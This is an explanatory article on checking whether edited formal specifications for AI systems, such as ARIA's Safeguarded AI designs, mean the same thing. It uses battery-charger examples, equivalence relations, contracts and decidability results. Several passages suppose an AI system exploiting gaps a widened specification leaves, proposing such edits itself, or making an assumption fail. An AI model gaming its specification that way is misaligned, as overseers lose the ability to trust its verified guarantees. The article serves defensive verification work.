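# Deciding whether two versions of a formal specification mean the same thing

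## Formal specifications in guaranteed-safe AI, and why their versions must be compared

A formal specification states, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, which of a system's possible behaviours are allowed and which are forbidden. Engineers write specifications for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, and then try to prove that what they built behaves only in allowed ways. They also edit the specifications, for example to fix a mistake or make a formula easier to read. An edit can rewrite every line without changing which behaviours are allowed, or change a single symbol and allow a behaviour that the old version ruled out. Deciding whether two versions mean the same thing therefore requires determining whether they allow the same behaviours. This matters for AI safety because some researchers want to use formal specifications to define what an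 AI system may do.

### A small specification and its meaning

Suppose an AI system runs the charger of a large battery. Three facts describe any moment of its operation. Write h for "the battery is hot", c for "the charger is on" and a for "the alarm works". One possible specification is

h → ¬c

which reads "if the battery is hot, the charger is not on". The arrow stands for *implies*. An implication fails in only one situation, when its left side is true and its right side false, so a cool battery satisfies the formula whatever the charger does. The sign ¬ stands for *not*. Two more connectives complete the vocabulary: *and*, with the sign ∧, needs both of its parts to be true, while *or*, with the sign ∨, needs at least one.

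Three facts, each true or false, give eight possible moments. The formula rules out two of them (a hot battery on charge, with the alarm working or broken) and allows the other six. If the specification has to hold at every moment, it allows every run that never passes through either forbidden moment. That set of runs is the specification's meaning, and many texts other than "h → ¬c" share it.

Call this formula the approved version, the one in force. A proposed version is an edited one that would replace it. Here are four.

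| Proposed version | Moments allowed, out of 8 | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| ¬(h ∧ c) | 6 | equivalent |
| (h ∧ a) → ¬c | 7 | widening |
| h → (¬c ∧ a) | 5 | narrowing |
| a → ¬c | 6 | both a widening and a narrowing |

The second row is the most worrying because adding "and the alarm works" to the safety rule lifts the ban on charging a hot battery whenever the alarm is broken. The engineer who adds it may well think the rule has become more careful. The moment "hot, charging, alarm broken" is a witness to the difference, a concrete case that one version allows and the other forbids. In the last row, the approved and proposed versions each allow six moments, but not the same six, so equal counts don't show that two versions mean the same thing.

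A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one case makes it true, and *valid* if every case does, so a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Let P be the approved version and Q the proposed one. The edit widens if Q ∧ ¬P is satisfiable, and any case that satisfies it is a witness. The edit narrows if P ∧ ¬Q is satisfiable. If neither formula is satisfiable, (P → Q) ∧ (Q → P) is valid and the two versions are equivalent. For the battery, anyone can check this on paper in eight lines. Specifications for real systems involve temperatures, delays and probabilities, so nobody can list all the cases.

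### World model, specification, verifier

In 2024, a group of researchers gave the name "guaranteed-safe AI" to a family of designs for AI systems with high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. The designs share three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A *specification* defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model, and the result is a certificate that others can audit.

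The battery example shows why a world model is needed. The AI system sets the charging current but not the temperature, so proving anything about h requires equations for how fast the cells heat up at a given current on a given day. David Dalrymple (2024) argued more generally in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, that a specification confined to an AI system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as robustness to adversarial inputs, but no kind of physical safety. Harm happens in the environment, so the specification must include requirements for the environment. Dalrymple concluded that teams of people have to audit the world models, since the certification depends on them.

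Dalrymple contrasted this design with the two usual ways of checking an AI model before release: running it on a finite set of test questions and having skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can reveal problems, but they don't give much assurance about situations that nobody tried. A proof could instead bound the probability of an unsafe outcome across an infinite family of starting conditions.

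Another advantage of a proof is that nobody needs to trust whoever found it. A small program can check each step, so an untrusted AI system can search for the proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, relies on this point but acknowledges that formal verification removes errors only relative to a specification. The specification may be incomplete, and the model of possible attacks may leave out real ones. ARIA therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack the verified systems.

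### ARIA's programme after May 2026

Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme to build the tools for designs of this kind, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's original plan was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI system within agreed specifications, and £18m was reserved for the machine learning this would need. By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled that part. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities in question would probably soon arrive by default.

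Programme director Nora Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. The £18m went to tooling. Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The two remaining areas of work are an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work, and applications, with cybersecurity first. ARIA is putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects, according to the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*.

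As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes in the new thesis, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For comparing versions, this matters more than the budget. The proof checker checks the proofs, but people still have to read the specifications, and Ammann wants tools to help them by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These specifications can be harder to read than a rule about a charger. One of Ammann's examples sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

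Version control has been among the aims from the start. In its first call for theory, still described on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asked for mathematical representations of models, specifications and proofs, and of incremental updates, or "patches", to them. Under the 2026 thesis, the toolkit would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and users could branch and merge them. When two edits conflict in a merge, the toolkit should report which constraint they violate. Ammann also wants "proof-aware writes", where the database can require a proof before accepting a change, though the protection this would give depends on what the proof has to show.

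### Why a widening breaks no proof

Let B be the set of behaviours that the AI system can produce in the world model, and let S be the set that the approved version of the specification allows. The existing proof establishes that B lies inside S. If someone proposes a version that allows a larger set S′ containing S, then B also lies inside S′. A checker might also require a proof that the approved version implies the proposed one, but that implication is true, and the person who wants the edit has every reason to prove it. The verifier then correctly accepts, because the AI system does satisfy the new specification. Likewise, if the permitted chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2%, every proof of the 1% limit also proves the 2% limit.

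Part of the trouble is that the revision has no effect in the world until the AI system changes. Suppose the present controller never charges a hot battery, so it passes verification against the proposed version, (h ∧ a) → ¬c. A year later the operator retrains the controller to earn more from the electricity market, and the new controller charges hot batteries whenever the alarm is down. It also passes. Both steps were correct by the verifier's standard, and only a comparison of the two versions would have caught the change in the specification's meaning. In Dalrymple's 2024 design, a training loop adapts an AI model until the verifier can pass it, so training may find and use any gap the specification leaves.

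A narrowing tends to be easier to notice. If the proposed version forbids something the AI system does, B no longer fits inside the allowed set, so no proof exists, the verifier refuses, and someone investigates. The verifier can also refuse when the system complies. For example, suppose the proof on file shows that the battery never exceeds 40 degrees, the true maximum is 35, and an edit lowers the limit from 45 to 38. The controller still complies, but someone has to find a proof of a tighter bound. A narrowing can go unnoticed if it forbids only things the system never did, but this doesn't reduce safety.

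Edits that do both are awkward, because a failure caused by one half can lead people to repair only that half. For example, the last row of the table, a → ¬c, forbids charging whenever the alarm works, so the proof fails at once and the engineer sees a complaint about a cool battery that cannot charge. The obvious repair is to limit the ban to hot batteries again. That gives (h ∧ a) → ¬c, the plain widening, and everything passes.

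Changing the assumptions around a specification can also weaken a safety guarantee, even if the specification's text stays the same. A safety proof establishes an implication that if the world behaves as the world model describes, the system meets the specification. If the world model is changed to exclude temperature sensor failures, the implication covers fewer situations and is therefore weaker, but every old proof remains valid. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, so no situation satisfies them and the implication holds for any AI system. A comparison of versions therefore has to cover the assumptions as well as the formula.

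So a database that accepts an edit whenever the current AI system still has a proof would reject many edits that narrow the specification but none that only widen it. To catch widenings, it has to compare the two versions and check that the proposed one implies the approved one. The need for this check grows with the number of edits. Both versions of the thesis expect AI systems to help write specifications, so edits may arrive faster than people can read them, and may come from the kind of system the specification is meant to restrain. Permission rules that already limit deployed AI agents raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

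### What text and tree comparisons miss

Quinn Dougherty (2024), in *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, asked a mailing list whether programmers' existing tools for tracking edits would be enough for ARIA's planned "distributed version control system for knowledge represented as mathematical world-models" and for specifications. Dougherty suggested git, the standard program for storing successive versions of text files, together with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every component that a project depends on, directly or indirectly. Ordinary lockfiles have trouble when one component needs a library later than version 15 and another needs the same library earlier than version 14. The package manager Nix avoids this conflict by isolating each component with its own dependencies, while still letting the user force agreement where it matters. Dougherty thought that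 a system that handled dependencies this way might be enough.

The others largely agreed with this approach for a first version. Owen Lynch of the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory, hoped that ARIA would start this way. A lockfile is useful for ruling out changes to the text, since the text is the same if no recorded component has changed. But a world model's content can change while every file stays the same, a point Dougherty credited to Ozzie of QURI, a group that works on forecasting tools. The model may read live data, such as a continuously updated inflation rate, and no stored version records what it was reading at a given moment.

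Git compares changed text line by line, and Lynch objected that this comparison might not mean anything in terms of the model. Lynch wanted to see "creation and deletion of entities/laws". One improvement is to compare syntax trees, which record how a formula is built from its parts. A tree comparison ignores line breaks and spacing, and can identify the rule that changed. Dougherty first thought such a tool might be worth developing, and reported nine days later that several existed.

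The size of a difference in text, or in a tree, is no guide to the size of the difference in meaning, as the battery formulas show. Changing h → ¬c to ¬(h ∧ c) replaces "implies" with "not" at the top of the tree and moves the parts beneath it, so a tree comparison shows a substantial rewrite even though the meaning is identical. Changing h → ¬c to (h ∧ a) → ¬c shows up as one small insertion, but it lifts the ban on c when h is true and a is false. If an edit in another file raises the temperature that counts as "hot", the formula's tree does not change at all, although its meaning does.

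Dougherty said the next question was "semantic diffs", comparisons that treat all texts with the same meaning as one. Lynch argued for starting on the theory at once, because a mistake still uncorrected by the second or third version of the toolkit would burden the whole programme. Dalrymple proposed storing models as structured databases, with each item labelled by the versions that contain it, so that an edit becomes a set of deletions and a set of additions around a shared core. That would make merging more intelligent, but Dalrymple granted that it is "still syntactic in some deeper way". Dalrymple pointed to e-graphs, data structures that hold many equal expressions together, as a way to represent real classes of equal meaning, but doubted that the programme would need anything so clever for merging. That may be right about merging, where the aim is to combine two people's work, but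 a reviewer who has to approve an edit needs to know how it changes the meaning. If a tree comparison only highlights "∧ a", the reviewer still has to work out that the charger may now run on a hot battery.

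## Choosing what counts as the same meaning

A reviewer needs a definition of "same meaning" to tell whether an edit changes a specification's meaning. Several definitions are in use, and they give different results for some edits. Renaming an internal variable in a battery's specification makes no difference to the battery's owner, but it may break every proof file that mentions the old name. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018) survey this problem in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* for *ontologies*, which are formal descriptions of a field's terms and the relations between them. They write that whether one version can safely replace another depends on the intended application.

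### From identical text to identical effects

The table lists five relations from strictest to loosest. Two versions that count as the same in one row also count as the same in every row below it. As before, h stands for "the battery is hot" and c for "the charger is on". The temperature t is in whole degrees, and m is an internal flag for a cooling mode.

| Relation | Two versions are the same if | A pair that passes here but fails one row up |
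|---|---|---|
| Identical text | every character matches, definitions included | (no row above) |
| Identical after unfolding | the formulas match once definitions replace all defined names | "safe", defined as h → ¬c, and plain h → ¬c |
| Logically equivalent | the same cases make both true, whatever the symbols stand for | h → ¬c and ¬(h ∧ c) |
| Equivalent given a background theory | they agree in every case that satisfies the theory | t > 45 → ¬c and t ≥ 46 → ¬c |
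| Same from outside | they allow the same combinations of visible facts | h → ¬c and (h → m) ∧ (m → ¬c), with m hidden |

The first row needs the words "definitions included" because an edit in another file can change which temperatures count as hot. Some frameworks also normalise the text before comparing it. *From Token Interfaces to Token Semantics* (2026), on specifications for digital tokens, calls two specifications syntactically equivalent if their normalised forms are identical. It also defines a looser equivalence that compares only what remains visible under a chosen abstraction.

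The strict relations have their uses. Konev, Ludwig and colleagues (2014), in *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, discuss an objection from other ontology researchers that logical equivalence can be too permissive. Two logically equivalent versions may carry contradictory comments, or one may use "not" and "or" where the other keeps to a simpler language that fast tools can read. Konev and colleagues agree that some applications need a comparison of structure. (For theorems in a proof assistant, logical equivalence even accepts unrelated statements, since both are true.)

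A background theory is a set of facts that both versions assume. In the fourth row, the theory is that t is a whole number. If t can be any real number, 45.5 degrees is a witness, because only the version with "t > 45" forbids charging there. A world model can also serve as the theory, but its assumptions must be chosen carefully. If the theory includes "the alarm always works", then (h ∧ a) → ¬c is equivalent to h → ¬c, and the check would treat the worst edit in the battery example as harmless. The more cases a theory excludes, the more pairs of versions it makes equivalent, and a contradictory theory makes all of them equivalent.

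The last row depends on which values of h and c the proposed version allows for at least one value of m. If the battery is hot, m has to be true, so the charger is off. If the battery is cool, m can be false, and the charger can be on or off. These are exactly the combinations that h → ¬c allows. The two formulas still differ when a cool battery is charging in cooling mode, which only the proposed version forbids, but someone who sees only the battery and the charger can't detect this difference.

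When behaviour unfolds over time, an outside observer sees traces, the sequences of visible steps in a run. *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language* (2025) compares traces in CSP, a mathematical language for communicating processes. It hides the implementation's internal events, then checks that every remaining trace is also a trace of the specification. Stricter relations, such as bisimulation, also compare the choices available at each step. Even when only traces matter, a stricter relation can be useful as a way to prove trace inclusion. *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (2026), for example, defines orders based on the structure of specifications and shows that they imply trace inclusion.

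*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that a comparison can hide intermediate steps that other components running in parallel can see, so a version that passes may leak a secret. A comparison of how two versions behave "from outside" therefore needs to specify the observer.

### Two questions and four outcomes

Except for the two textual relations, each of these equivalences combines the two one-sided checks already used on the battery edits, one for widening and one for narrowing. The two checks together have four possible outcomes.

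| Does the edit allow anything new? | Does it forbid anything old? | The proposed version is |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | wider |
| no | yes | narrower |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe (2010), in *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing*, built a command that gives exactly these four answers for two kinds of software diagram. One of their examples is a model of a company. Engineers wanted to limit employees to two tasks each, and to record that managers are employees too. The comparison found a witness for the intended change, an employee with three tasks, which the new version forbids. In the other direction it found a manager who manages themselves, which the old version had ruled out. So an edit meant as a repair turned out to be incomparable with the original, and the witness gave the engineers something concrete to take back to the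 domain expert. (For this kind of diagram, the tool only searches for witnesses up to a size that the user sets, so "equivalent" means equivalent up to that size.)

The proposed version *refines* the approved version if it allows nothing that the approved version forbids. Every system that satisfies the proposed version then also satisfies the approved one, so anything people have proved about all systems meeting the approved version still holds. This one-sided check is enough for a reviewer who only wants to stop an AI system from gaining new freedoms. A customer who relies on being able to charge a cool battery at any time needs the opposite check, that the edit hasn't forbidden anything useful.

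Refinement is a poor guide to safety when the specification requires an action, partly because of what a trace records. Suppose the approved version requires an alarm after overheating. Its traces are the empty one, "hot", and "hot, alarm", because an observer may stop watching at any point. If the proposed version removes the alarm, only the empty trace and "hot" remain. Both are traces of the approved version, so the check passes. A process that never does anything refines every specification in this sense. CSP's stronger *failures* model also records which steps a process can refuse after each trace. After "hot", the proposed version can refuse "alarm" but the approved one can't, so the edit fails the check under this model.

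Comparing complete runs instead of traces avoids this problem, since a run that ends without the alarm violates the approved version. A narrower version can still do harm in two ways. It can forbid a protective action that the approved version permitted but didn't require, such as an early shutdown when a sensor behaves oddly. It can also contradict a requirement. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives a specification for emergency braking in which the controller has to command a stop when an obstacle is dangerously close. Suppose a new version adds the rule "never command a stop on a motorway". It refines the old version, but it allows no behaviour when an obstacle is dangerously close on a motorway. A runtime monitor that enforced the new rule would block the stop command. In the extreme case, a specification that forbids everything refines every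 other specification.

A one-sided check is therefore enough if the specification only forbids things and nobody depends on what it permits. If the specification requires actions, the reviewer should also check that the proposed version allows the controller at least one response in every situation possible under the world model.

### Specifications that rest on an assumption

Many specifications have the form "if the assumption A holds, then the guarantee G holds", or A → G. For example, A could be "the temperature sensor works" and G "the charger switches off within a second of overheating". Suppose an engineer adds a second assumption B, "the mains voltage is steady", so that the specification becomes (A and B) → G. Both versions are satisfied whenever G holds, so they can differ only when the charger fails to switch off in time.

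| A: sensor works | B: voltage steady | A → G, when G fails | (A ∧ B) → G, when G fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | forbidden | forbidden |
| true | false | forbidden | **allowed** |
| false | true | allowed | allowed |
| false | false | allowed | allowed |

The edit allows the charger to keep heating the battery whenever the voltage fluctuates. Adding "and the alarm works" to the rule about hot batteries widened the specification for the same reason. Anything added to the left of the arrow either widens the specification or leaves it unchanged, while anything added to the right either narrows it or leaves it unchanged.

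How much this matters depends on what systems do once an assumption has failed, which a specification of this form does not restrict. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. The paper is about programs that construct a system automatically from its specification, and such a program may not produce the sensible behaviour if the specification doesn't require it. Training an AI system until it passes a verifier could have the same effect.

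A system may also be able to make the assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. Their formal example is a system that must grant every request in the next step. It may assume that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the users must either repeat it or stop making requests, and either breaks the assumption. To rule out such cases, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the system does. When an edit adds an assumption, it is also useful to check whether the AI system itself could make that assumption fail.

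Some widenings of this kind are justified. Narter and colleagues adapted their braking example from earlier work, which assumed that urgent conditions clear again and again, and that warning conditions do too. The two conditions could still alternate forever, which would prevent the car from ever moving, although the specification required it to keep moving from time to time. They replaced the assumption with a stronger one, that moments free of both conditions keep recurring. The specification then permits a car to stand still forever if the two conditions alternate without a gap, which seems right. A comparison should report the widening, and a person should then decide whether to accept it.

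Engineers often keep the assumption and the guarantee apart, as a pair (A, G) called a *contract*. For an approved contract (A₁, G₁) and a proposed one (A₂, G₂), the definition of refinement that Narter and colleagues use has two conditions:

A₁ → A₂ and (A₂ → G₂) → (A₁ → G₁)

The proposed contract may not assume more than the approved one, and every system that satisfies the proposed guarantee must also satisfy the approved one. A guarantee applies only when its contract's assumption holds, so *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) first replaces each guarantee with "the guarantee holds or the assumption fails".

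A contract separates assumptions from guarantees, a distinction that is lost in the single formula A → G. For example, a contract might have no assumption and the guarantee "if the sensor works, the charger switches off in time". Moving "the sensor works" from the guarantee to the assumption gives an equivalent formula, so exactly the same chargers comply. But the first condition now fails, since the approved contract accepted every environment and the proposed one accepts only those with a working sensor. Someone now has a duty to maintain the sensor, which comparing the formulas would not reveal.

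### Versions that use different words

So far, both versions have used the same symbols in the same sense. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) points out that trace equivalence and bisimulation depend on this. The condition fails when labels change between versions. Gheyi, Massoni and Borba similarly object that the usual equivalence notions for object models, which describe the kinds of things in a program, assume identical names. They propose a notion that abstracts from names and auxiliary elements.

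A pure renaming is easy to check by substituting the old names back and comparing the versions. Other edits need a translation. If the approved version measures temperature in Celsius as t and the proposed version measures it in Fahrenheit as f, adding f = 1.8t + 32 to the background theory shows that "t > 45" and "f > 113" agree. Somebody has to check the translation, because it is an assumption. For example, if the proposed version replaces "the battery is hot" with "the sensor reads hot", a translation that equates the two phrases makes the versions equivalent and hides every case in which the sensor is wrong. Botoeva and colleagues describe a test that catches some bad translations. When both versions are combined with the translation, neither should gain new consequences in its own vocabulary.

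Edits also introduce new symbols. A *conservative extension* keeps all the old statements and adds others, without creating any new consequence that uses only the old symbols. The standard example is adding a definition. Suppose an engineer adds a symbol d for "degraded", defined as true exactly when the battery is hot or the alarm is broken. The new version isn't logically equivalent to the old one, which implies nothing about d. But any case that satisfies the old version also satisfies the new one once d is set according to its definition, with the old facts unchanged, so the definition excludes nothing. If the engineer then adds d → ¬c, the extension is no longer conservative, because "if the alarm is broken, the charger is off" now follows, which is a narrowing in the old vocabulary.

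If the proposed version isn't an extension of the approved one, the reviewer can compare the two over their shared symbols only. One way is to *forget* the other symbols, which means finding a formula that uses only the shared symbols and has the same consequences over them. The reviewer can forget a true-or-false symbol by replacing it with "true" in one copy of the formula and "false" in another, then joining the copies with "or". In (h → m) ∧ (m → ¬c), setting m to true leaves ¬c and setting it to false leaves ¬h. Joined, they give ¬h ∨ ¬c, which is equivalent to h → ¬c. But Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, note that in many of the logics used for ontologies, a formula over only the shared symbols with the same consequences need not exist.

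Comparing only shared symbols doesn't settle what the approved version implied about things it never mentioned. Ringert, Rumpe and Stachon (2023), in *On Implementing Open World Semantic Differencing for Class Diagrams*, distinguish a *closed-world* reading, under which whatever a diagram doesn't mention cannot occur, from an *open-world* reading, under which it may or may not occur. The open-world reading suits early design, when engineers keep adding elements. For an AI system, the choice of reading can reverse the result of the comparison. For example, the proposed version might be the first to mention selling power to the grid, and permit it only at night. Under the closed-world reading, the approved version ruled out all sales, so the proposal widens what the system may do. Under the open-world reading, the approved version left sales unrestricted, so the proposal narrows it.

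### Logical difference between medical ontologies

Konev and colleagues compared real versions of a specification over a chosen vocabulary. They defined the *logical difference* as the statements in that vocabulary that follow from one version but not from the other. They used their program CEX2 to find this difference between the January and July 2009 releases of SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records with more than 300,000 terms. Because no hospital department uses all of it, they repeated the comparison for 159 smaller vocabularies that the British health service uses for particular purposes.

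In 41 of the 159 vocabularies, the July release implied something that the January release didn't. The size of a vocabulary was a poor predictor of how many terms the program flagged. In the "Diagnosis" vocabulary, which has 75,879 terms, it flagged 12,409 because the July release implied something new about what they are. It flagged only 22 in another vocabulary with 90,503 terms. Comparing only the hierarchies, which record which terms are kinds of other terms, would have found 5,406 of the 12,409 and none of the 22.

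One of the new consequences in the July release was that drawing blood for a blood test has an evaluation procedure as its focus. This followed from an edit to a more general entry, "laboratory test", which the July release classified as an evaluation procedure as well as a laboratory procedure. The entries for drawing blood and for blood tests had not changed, so a reviewer who read only those would have found no edit.

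The team also compared consecutive versions of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, 71 in all, over the terms they shared. The number of affected terms was usually modest but jumped to 33,487 in one update. Most such peaks came from changes to a few very general concepts. Before comparing versions, the researchers had to delete the statements that CEX2 couldn't handle, typically 5–8% of each version, so the comparison could have missed differences that depended on those statements.

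In both experiments, the reported figures cover only the consequences that the newer version added. These are narrowings, because each added consequence rules out something the older version allowed. Finding widenings requires the reverse comparison, which looks for consequences that the newer version lost.

The result also depends on which questions are used to compare the versions. Suppose one version includes the statement "every charger has a breaker as a part" and the other omits it. The shared vocabulary contains "charger" and "breaker" but not "has as a part". Given a record of one charger, both versions give the same answer to "is this item a breaker?", but only the first implies that the answer to "is there a breaker anywhere?" is yes.

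Two versions that agree over their shared symbols may stop agreeing after the same edit is made to both. This forklift example follows an abstract one from Konev and colleagues. Both versions include "every forklift has a lead battery". One adds that an item is hazardous exactly if it has a toxic part, the other only that every hazardous item has a toxic part. If "has a part" lies outside the shared vocabulary, CEX2's kind of comparison finds no difference. But if "lead batteries are toxic" is then added to both, the version with "exactly if" implies that every forklift is hazardous, and the other doesn't. Logically equivalent versions stay equivalent when the same statement is added to both, but anyone who uses a looser relation has to repeat the comparison when the surrounding statements change.

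### A procedure for choosing the relation

1. List everyone and everything that depends on the specification, including operators, monitors, proofs and other components. If a tool or proof script reads the formula itself, start with identity after unfolding, since even a logically equivalent rewrite may break it.
2. For each observer, write down which symbols and steps they can see. Hide a symbol only if no observer can see it and no later statement will use it. Otherwise, require logical equivalence or equivalence given a background theory.
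3. Put into the background theory only facts that somebody has checked, and use the same theory for both versions. If the edit changes an assumption or the world model, compare the versions as contracts.
4. For new symbols, decide whether the approved version forbade what it didn't mention. For a list of things an AI system may do, the closed-world reading is the safer default.
5. Ask who would be harmed by a widening and who by a narrowing. Check both directions if the specification requires an action or if anyone relies on a permission.
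6. If the observers need different relations, use one strict enough for all of them. For an operator who sees only the charger and a proof that mentions the cooling flag, that means keeping the flag in the comparison.

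## Which comparisons can be decided, and at what cost

Once a reviewer has chosen a relation, the next step is to check whether it holds between the two versions. Listing the cases works for the battery's three facts, but when a specification covers infinitely many cases, there may be no program that can do the check for any two versions. A question is *decidable* if some program always stops with the right answer, and *undecidable* if none does.

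### A comparison that no program can always make

The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is whether a given program ever stops on a given input. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If a program H always gave the correct result, someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if H outputs "runs forever". H is therefore wrong about D, so no correct H exists.

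Now take any program M, with its input built in, and two specifications for a device that receives a whole number n and returns 0 or 1. Version A requires the output 0 for every n. Version B requires 1 if M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Both are easy to check on any single input, because running M for n steps always finishes. If M halts at its fourth step, the two versions require these outputs:

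| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If M never halts, version B requires 0 everywhere, just like version A. So the versions are equivalent exactly when M never halts. A program that could compare all such specifications could be used to solve the halting problem, because we could write version B for any M and compare it with version A. No program can solve the halting problem, so no such comparison program exists. This kind of argument is called a *reduction*.

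The one-sided check for widenings fails in the same way. Suppose the approved version requires the charger to be off at every minute, and the proposed version permits charging at minute n if M has halted within n steps. The edit is then a widening exactly if M halts. Even a simple M can make this hard to decide. For example, M might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so a reviewer would have to prove the conjecture to certify that the edit isn't a widening.

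*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) proves that equivalence is undecidable for primitive recursive functions. These are, roughly, the functions that a program can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins. Such programs always stop, so requiring that a specification can be evaluated on every input in finite time is not enough to make comparison decidable.

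### Finding a difference and ruling one out

A simple search tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first witness, an input where the versions disagree. It finds one if M halts and runs forever otherwise. After a million inputs without a disagreement, the reviewer knows only that any witness lies further out. There is no general way to compute from the two texts how far the search has to go, because searching that far would decide whether the versions differ. The existence of a difference is *semi-decidable*, meaning a program can confirm every "yes" but may never stop when the answer is "no".

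A proof can sometimes confirm equivalence where the search for a witness can't. If M is visibly a loop with no exit, a one-line proof is enough. But no sound proof system has a proof for every equivalent pair. If one did, we could decide equivalence by alternating steps of the search for a witness with steps of a search through all possible proofs, because one of the two searches would succeed for every pair.

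Even the search for a witness works only if the check of each case finishes. If one version returns 0 on input 7 and the second is still running after an hour, the second version may return 0 in the next second or never return anything. Matos shows that for programs that may run forever, neither equivalence nor difference is semi-decidable. The proof takes any program f and builds a program g that runs f on the input and then returns 0. The program g is equivalent to the program that always returns 0 exactly when f stops on every input, and deciding whether f does so is harder than the halting problem.

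First-order logic adds "for all" and "there is" to the connectives, so a formula can describe arbitrary objects and the relations between them. Which search is sure to succeed depends on whether infinite collections of objects count as cases. If they do, every valid formula has a proof, by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, so a search through proofs finds every equivalence. That search may miss differences, though, and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that equivalence is undecidable. If only finite collections count, a search through collections of one object, two objects and so on finds every difference, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no proof search can then find every equivalence. Counting only finite collections is natural for a list of users and files, which is always finite.

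### Rice's theorem and its limits

Rice's theorem extends undecidability from equivalence to almost every question about what programs compute. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. The proof is another reduction. Suppose that a program p has the property and an endless loop doesn't. (If the loop has it, the argument works for the opposite property.) For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M halts, does whatever p does. The new program has the property exactly when M halts.

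If people may write specifications as arbitrary programs, no program can tell for every proposed version whether it is equivalent to the approved one, even if the approved version is simple and never changes. The same limit applies to checking for a single danger, such as whether a version ever permits charging above 60 degrees, because that is also a question about behaviour.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a specification's text, such as whether a formula mentions the charger. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies the theorem to traits such as being an "intelligent moral machine", but cautions that the theorem doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. A question that is undecidable in general can still be easy to answer for nearly every edit that engineers make.

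Rice's theorem also assumes a language that can express every program. Matos points out that the theorem is false for primitive recursive functions. For example, one can decide whether such a function returns 0 on input 0 by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) describes exactly which questions are decidable in languages where every program stops. Some of these questions depend on the function's outputs for finitely many inputs, and others on how simple a program can be and still produce the same first outputs.

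An example of the second kind uses a numbering of all programs in the language and a limit h(n) that grows with n. The question is whether, for every n, some program numbered at most h(n) produces the same first n outputs as the program under review. If that program is number 50, it meets the condition itself once h(n) reaches 50, so only the finitely many smaller values of n need checking. Versions A and B show that equivalence remains undecidable, so a language has to rule out more than endless loops to make it decidable.

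### The cost of comparing facts and numbers

A decidable comparison can still take too long. Thirty true-or-false facts give more than a billion cases. For propositional logic, the logic of the battery formulas, Stephen Cook's 1971 work implies that equivalence is *coNP-complete*. Checking a witness that two formulas differ is quick, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially many steps on some formulas. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always", "next" and "until", so a formula can describe a whole run. A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding equivalence in this logic is *PSPACE-complete*. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formulas, but the known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

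Linear integer arithmetic, or Presburger arithmetic, lets a formula add and compare whole numbers, multiply them by constants, and use the *quantifiers* "for all" and "there is". *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (Haase, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the decidability of this arithmetic to Mojżesz Presburger, who showed in 1929 how to remove the quantifiers. For example, "there is a whole number x with t = 2x" becomes "t is even". Removing all the quantified variables from a sentence leaves comparisons between constants, which a computer can evaluate.

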